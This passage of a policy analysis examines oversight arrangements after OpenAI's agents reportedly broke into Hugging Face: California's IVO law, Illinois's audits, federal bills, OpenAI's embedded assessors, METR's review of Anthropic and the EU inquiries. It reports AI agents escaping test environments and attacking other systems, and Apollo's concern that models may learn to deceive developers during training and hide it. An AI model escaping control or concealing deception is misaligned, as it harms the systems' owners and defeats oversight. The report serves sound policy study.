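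By January 2026 the bill no longer included the legal protection and now centred on a state commission on AI standards and safety. According to Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), the commission would have designated IVOs, which could certify AI models and withdraw the certificates of those that fell short. Opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, and an association of lawyers who represent consumers. The trade association TechNet complained that the scheme lacked clear incentives. The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7.

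When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the bill on 1 July, the proposed commission had seven seats. Two were for AI businesses, one large and one small, and the others were for an accountant, an academic, the attorney general, a civil society representative and a workers' representative. Appointed members would have served four-year terms. The advocacy group Encode objected that the governor would appoint too many members, so the committee gave each house of the legislature one appointment. The commission would have written one set of standards for compliance with the law and a more demanding set for safety.

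The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough to set standards for fields as different as health care, transport and finance. It said established standards organisations bring together thousands of specialists over many years. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's usual procedure for making regulations, with public comment and court review. The committee thought these concerns reasonable enough to suggest that McNerney build the commission more fully into an existing agency or have working groups draft the standards.

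SB 813 still included the commission on 13 August. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) records only a smaller change, which stopped the bill from depending on the passage of AB 1405. By the final votes on 30 August, legislators had removed the commission and the two sets of standards. The enacted law gives the work to an existing agency and requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

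The Chamber's objection about expertise most likely explains this outcome, because the outcome is so close to what the committee suggested. Cost may also have contributed. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the auditor register alone would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

The commission therefore disappeared within six weeks of OpenAI's admission that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, while public concern about AI was high. The Senate approved the weaker bill 39 to 0, as LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows. Some senators may have changed their minds because of the attack, and others because the weaker bill contained less that they opposed.

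Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor's appointees will write most of the rules for IVOs, and later governors' appointees can revise them. Commissioners appointed by several authorities for fixed terms would have been harder for one governor to replace.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois had already gone further when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the law requires companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue to commission an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028.

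The auditors are entitled to all the material they reasonably need. Their report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain any important departures. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The auditors must name the people who did the work, describe their methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see the full report, but the public gets only a summary that the developer publishes.

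A company could pass such an audit and still be dangerous, because the law requires each developer to write its own plan for preventing catastrophes and then follow it. An auditor can catch a company that skipped a test it had promised, but a company that promised very little can pass more easily. Outside certification of chemical plants had a similar weakness. The Illinois law also requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, and few exist for AI.

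California's rules are due on the day the Illinois duty begins. A developer that needs an auditor for Illinois might prefer one that California has approved as an IVO, which would make IVO status worth having even though no Californian company must hire one.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. A duty that applies equally to both companies puts each at less of a disadvantage than opening up to review alone would. Supporting the bill in 2026 also required little of them in the short term, because the first audits were more than a year away.

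### Proposals in Congress

The most detailed federal plan also predates the attack. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, and the FRONTIER Act developed from it. Under the draft, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year.

These IVOs would judge more than the auditors in Illinois, because they would assess whether a developer's safety plan was adequate as well as whether the developer followed it. The developer would have to give them unredacted documents, records and access to staff. The center would receive the results, discipline IVOs that perform poorly and publish summaries of the combined findings. It could also refer suspected violations to the attorney general. An IVO with these powers could have asked OpenAI's managers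 why they let testing continue in June, a question outside the agreement that METR accepted in July. But it would still be an auditor working on a schedule, and the draft's main provisions do not create a separate body to investigate accidents.

Other bills deal with incidents more directly. Senator Mark Warner proposed one on AI incidents, and the AI Kill Switch Act includes a duty to report. As the state reporting laws show, officials can learn from such reports that something went wrong without anyone being required to investigate why.

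In November members of both parties proposed a board to review cyber and AI failures (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The proposal resembles the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members the government dismissed in January 2025. It came amid a series of technology outages. The government and the companies said there was no sign that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack, according to the Associated Press. A board created by Congress would at least have a basis in statute, which the earlier one lacked. How much it could learn from an unwilling company would depend on its staff and on whether it could subpoena evidence.

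None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and two months later, on 16 November, OpenAI announced that staff from four safety and research organisations would become "embedded assessors". They would see some unreleased models and parts of the training process, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

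One of the four, Apollo Research, had published its view on 5 July of the access outside evaluators need. Apollo argued that tests of a finished model can come too late, because a model might start to deceive its developers halfway through training and later learn to hide it, so that the final version looks safe. According to MINT Research's summary, Apollo therefore proposed three levels of access. At the first, evaluators test intermediate versions of the model. At the second, they also examine the training data and records of the model's behaviour during training. At the third, they review the developer's decisions, including what staff did when they saw warning signs.

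OpenAI's programme goes some way towards the first two levels. The third depends heavily on people, and the programme's terms restrict access to them. OpenAI approves in advance which employees may speak to Apollo. Apollo's assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

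These limits would have mattered in July, when an outsider would have needed employees' messages and recollections to piece together the missed warnings. The rule about unapproved staff became more discouraging after the autumn dispute over two dismissed researchers' contact with outside groups, because employees with awkward facts to share now know that the company will hear about the conversation first.

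OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and they have a process for requesting company statements about things they learn informally. OpenAI has a fair point that some company had to try this first. Assessors who stay for months may also notice more than METR's three investigators could in six days, but OpenAI can change the terms whenever it likes.

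California cannot order a better review either. Michael Chen, the AI science adviser at the state's Office of Emergency Services, said in August that he wanted a "third-party deep dive" into how training had contributed to the attack, but his office has no power to commission one.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic had already proposed a legal framework for outside review in June. Independent evaluators would read a developer's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and question the company. They would then publish their own assessment, stating where they disagreed and whether the company had been right to withhold information from the public version. Evaluators would have to protect trade secrets but would otherwise be largely free to criticise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the system he wanted to the regulation of aircraft.

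On 20 October METR published a similar review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against people's intentions was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

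Examples left out of the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Readers cannot check those examples, but they know what METR concluded from them, which they could not have learned from the company's report alone. In November, METR published another assessment, this one of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. It prompted calls for regulation.

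Both reviews are good evidence that an invited reviewer can be blunt, but weaker evidence about what happens when a review threatens a product launch. METR needed Anthropic's consent, and Anthropic's proposal would make such reviews compulsory only if legislators adopted it.

### The brokers' model

In 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also discussed a shared standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. FINRA is a private non-profit organisation, funded by its members' fees, that writes rules for its members, inspects them and can fine or expel them. It is effective because the law requires nearly every firm that trades shares for the public to join, and has the SEC approve FINRA's rules and hear appeals against its penalties.

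The three companies could copy FINRA's committees and inspections by agreement, but only Congress could make membership compulsory and put a regulator above the new body. Without compulsory membership and a regulator, the body would be closer to the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in its early years. Competitors that agree to delay their products could also face an antitrust case.

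Legal backing doesn't guarantee a regulator's independence either. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in many large Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the dealers' margins wide. FINRA's predecessor, the dealers' own association, had failed to stop this. After an investigation, the SEC censured the association in 1996, and it separated its regulatory work from running the market. Christie and Schultz could discover the pattern because share prices are public. Outsiders have no comparable record of AI companies' internal tests, so a captured AI standards body might go unnoticed for longer.

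### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission did not need new powers or a new expert body after the attack. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026 and include fining providers and restricting the sale of their models. Stan notes that Europe had also appointed 60 independent experts in June. They form a scientific panel that can warn the Commission about dangerous models and help it assess them.

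By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to a Euronews report that The Next Web repeated. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

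A formal investigation could obtain what METR could not, because the Commission can fine a company that refuses access or gives misleading answers. However, some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover this kind of testing. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that it stopped applying once the agents were operating on the internet. If the Commission lost that argument, Europe's strongest powers would not cover a company's most advanced models until the company put them on the market.

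### What the disclosure changed

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | AB 1405 introduced in California |
| April 2025 | SB 813, now an AI bill, clears its first Senate committee |
| August 2025 | AB 1405 stalls in a Senate committee |
| January 2026 | California's Senate passes SB 813, with a commission |
| May 2026 | Illinois's legislature passes SB 315 |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft; Anthropic's proposal for compulsory outside evaluation |
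| 6 July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 |
| 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16–21 July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI, disclose the attack |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 30 August 2026 | Final votes on SB 813, without a commission |
| 9 September 2026 | California's governor signs SB 813 and AB 1405 |
| 12 September 2026 | Altman promises "employee-like access" |
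| Mid-October 2026 | Reports of the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 20 October 2026 | METR's review of Anthropic's risk report |
| 16 November 2026 | OpenAI announces its embedded assessors |
| 18 November 2026 | Report of a bill for a cyber and AI review board |
| 4 December 2026 | Report that the Commission plans formal investigations |

The Illinois law and the Great American AI Act draft came before the attack, so it cannot have caused them. It might have sped up the Californian laws. FastDemocracy's *AB 1405* (2025) shows that the auditor bill had been stalled since August 2025. The bill was still stalled on 1 July 2026 but was law by early September. Newsom also signed both bills three weeks before his deadline.

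There are reasons to doubt that the attack made a large difference, though. The legislators behind the two bills had agreed to combine their efforts before it happened. California's legislative session ended on 31 August, so both bills faced that deadline regardless of the attack. And on 13 August, with the attack still in the news, the Assembly Appropriations Committee held back two other AI bills, one on AI agents and one on AI in critical infrastructure.

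The effect is clearest where somebody already had the power to act. The Commission could send questions within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers, and Altman could grant access by announcing it. His promise directly followed the attack, but OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid looking less open than Anthropic, which had said it would set up a similar programme. American legislators had to create new powers, and in the five months after the attack they produced only a voluntary scheme they had been drafting since 2025.

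### How independent the new arrangements are

| Reviewer | Who created it, and who can end it? | Who pays? | Who chooses the reviewers? | Can they compel evidence? | Can they publish without the firm's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's IVOs | The legislature; an agency can remove an IVO's status | The company under review may pay | The company, from those the agency approves | No | The law requires only a yearly report on methods and funding |
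| Illinois's auditors | The legislature | The developer | The developer | They are entitled to what they reasonably need | The developer publishes a summary; state officials can see the full report |
| IVOs in the Great American AI Act draft | Congress, if it passes the plan | The developer hires them | The developer, from a licensed list | Yes, including access to staff | A federal center would publish combined findings |
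| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI | No outside rule | OpenAI | No | Depends on each agreement |
| METR's review of Anthropic | METR and Anthropic, by agreement | METR, which takes no money from AI companies | METR | No | It published its conclusions, but some examples stayed private |
| European Commission | EU law | The EU budget | The Commission | Yes, backed by fines | Yes, within confidentiality rules |

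Only the Commission is independent of the companies on all five questions, but it is a regulator that might have to investigate its own earlier decisions. Of the enacted American laws, only Illinois's gives reviewers a right to evidence. No American reviewer in the table is responsible for investigating an incident soon after it happens.

### Auditors whom their clients pay

Critics of the state laws can point to Enron's well-paid auditor, Arthur Andersen. Even if an IVO's fee doesn't depend on the result, a developer can replace a strict IVO with a more lenient one the next year, so an IVO that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Companies that need an ethics board for a drug trial can already shop around this way.

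Refusing the companies' money avoids part of the problem. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, takes no cash from frontier developers or their executives, but like METR, it accepts free use of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. Charitable donations are also unlikely to cover yearly audits of every large developer.

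Brundage has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". A state agency might, for example, assign each developer an auditor from the register and send the developer the bill. The auditor would then have no reason to please the client, and the public would not have to pay. Anthropic's June proposal included another solution, a common fund that companies pay into. Neither California nor Illinois adopted either idea, though California's agency could still address the conflict of interest when it writes its criteria.

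Companies object that auditors might leak trade secrets. In the summer, AVERI and Google tested a technical solution. AVERI wanted to test a Gemini model on unpublished questions without showing them to Google, and Google did not want to hand over the model. They used a protected computer that keeps its contents hidden even from its owner. After both sides approved the program, it ran AVERI's encrypted questions through the encrypted model. Only AVERI could read the answers.

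The trial worked, but Google's own services verified that the machine was secure, and AVERI could not inspect all of the code. Google received the results in confidence, and the public got no score. The method suits tests of a model's behaviour but would not help an auditor who needs to know why a manager ignored an alert.

### Federal override

Congress can override state laws, so a weak federal law could replace a stronger state one. The industry has a reasonable case for national rules. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's bills because they would add a separate state system while national and international standards were still developing. TechNet pointed to similar but not identical proposals in Ohio and Connecticut, and warned that a developer might face conflicting definitions of good practice. OpenAI supported the bills but said it would prefer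 Congress to require independent assessments nationally.

To limit the conflict, California's law requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to accept audits that companies have already commissioned for similar purposes. The federal draft also uses IVOs, so organisations that qualify in California could probably apply for a federal licence. A working state scheme may also improve the federal law that replaces it. In 1974 Congress required ethics committees across the country because officials had already shown they could run them.

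This reply is convincing only if Congress sets standards at least as high as the states'. A federal law that replaced Illinois's audits with voluntary guidelines would leave the public less protected.

### The cost to small companies

Illinois's audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and California requires nobody to hire an auditor, so small developers have less to fear from these laws than complaints about red tape suggest. But customers or insurers might come to expect an IVO's approval, and a young company would then have to pay for an assessment that is legally optional. SB 813 requires the agency to consult as appropriate and lists start-ups among the groups it can consult, which gives them a chance to raise the problem before the criteria are final.

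California's register may put small auditors at a disadvantage. Auditors must pay a yearly fee to stay on it, and the legislature has not set the amount. If the register cost $5 million a year, the low end of the agency's estimate for the earlier version, and 50 auditors split the full cost equally, each would owe $100,000. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a university laboratory or a new non-profit might decide not to stay on the register. Licensed accountants can also avoid some of the register's reporting and independence rules because their profession already regulates them.

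The state could base the registration fee on an auditor's income or cover part of the cost itself, and Anthropic's proposal includes public money for new evaluators. If only a few large firms can afford to register, developers will have fewer auditors to choose from, and the agency may hesitate to remove one from the register.
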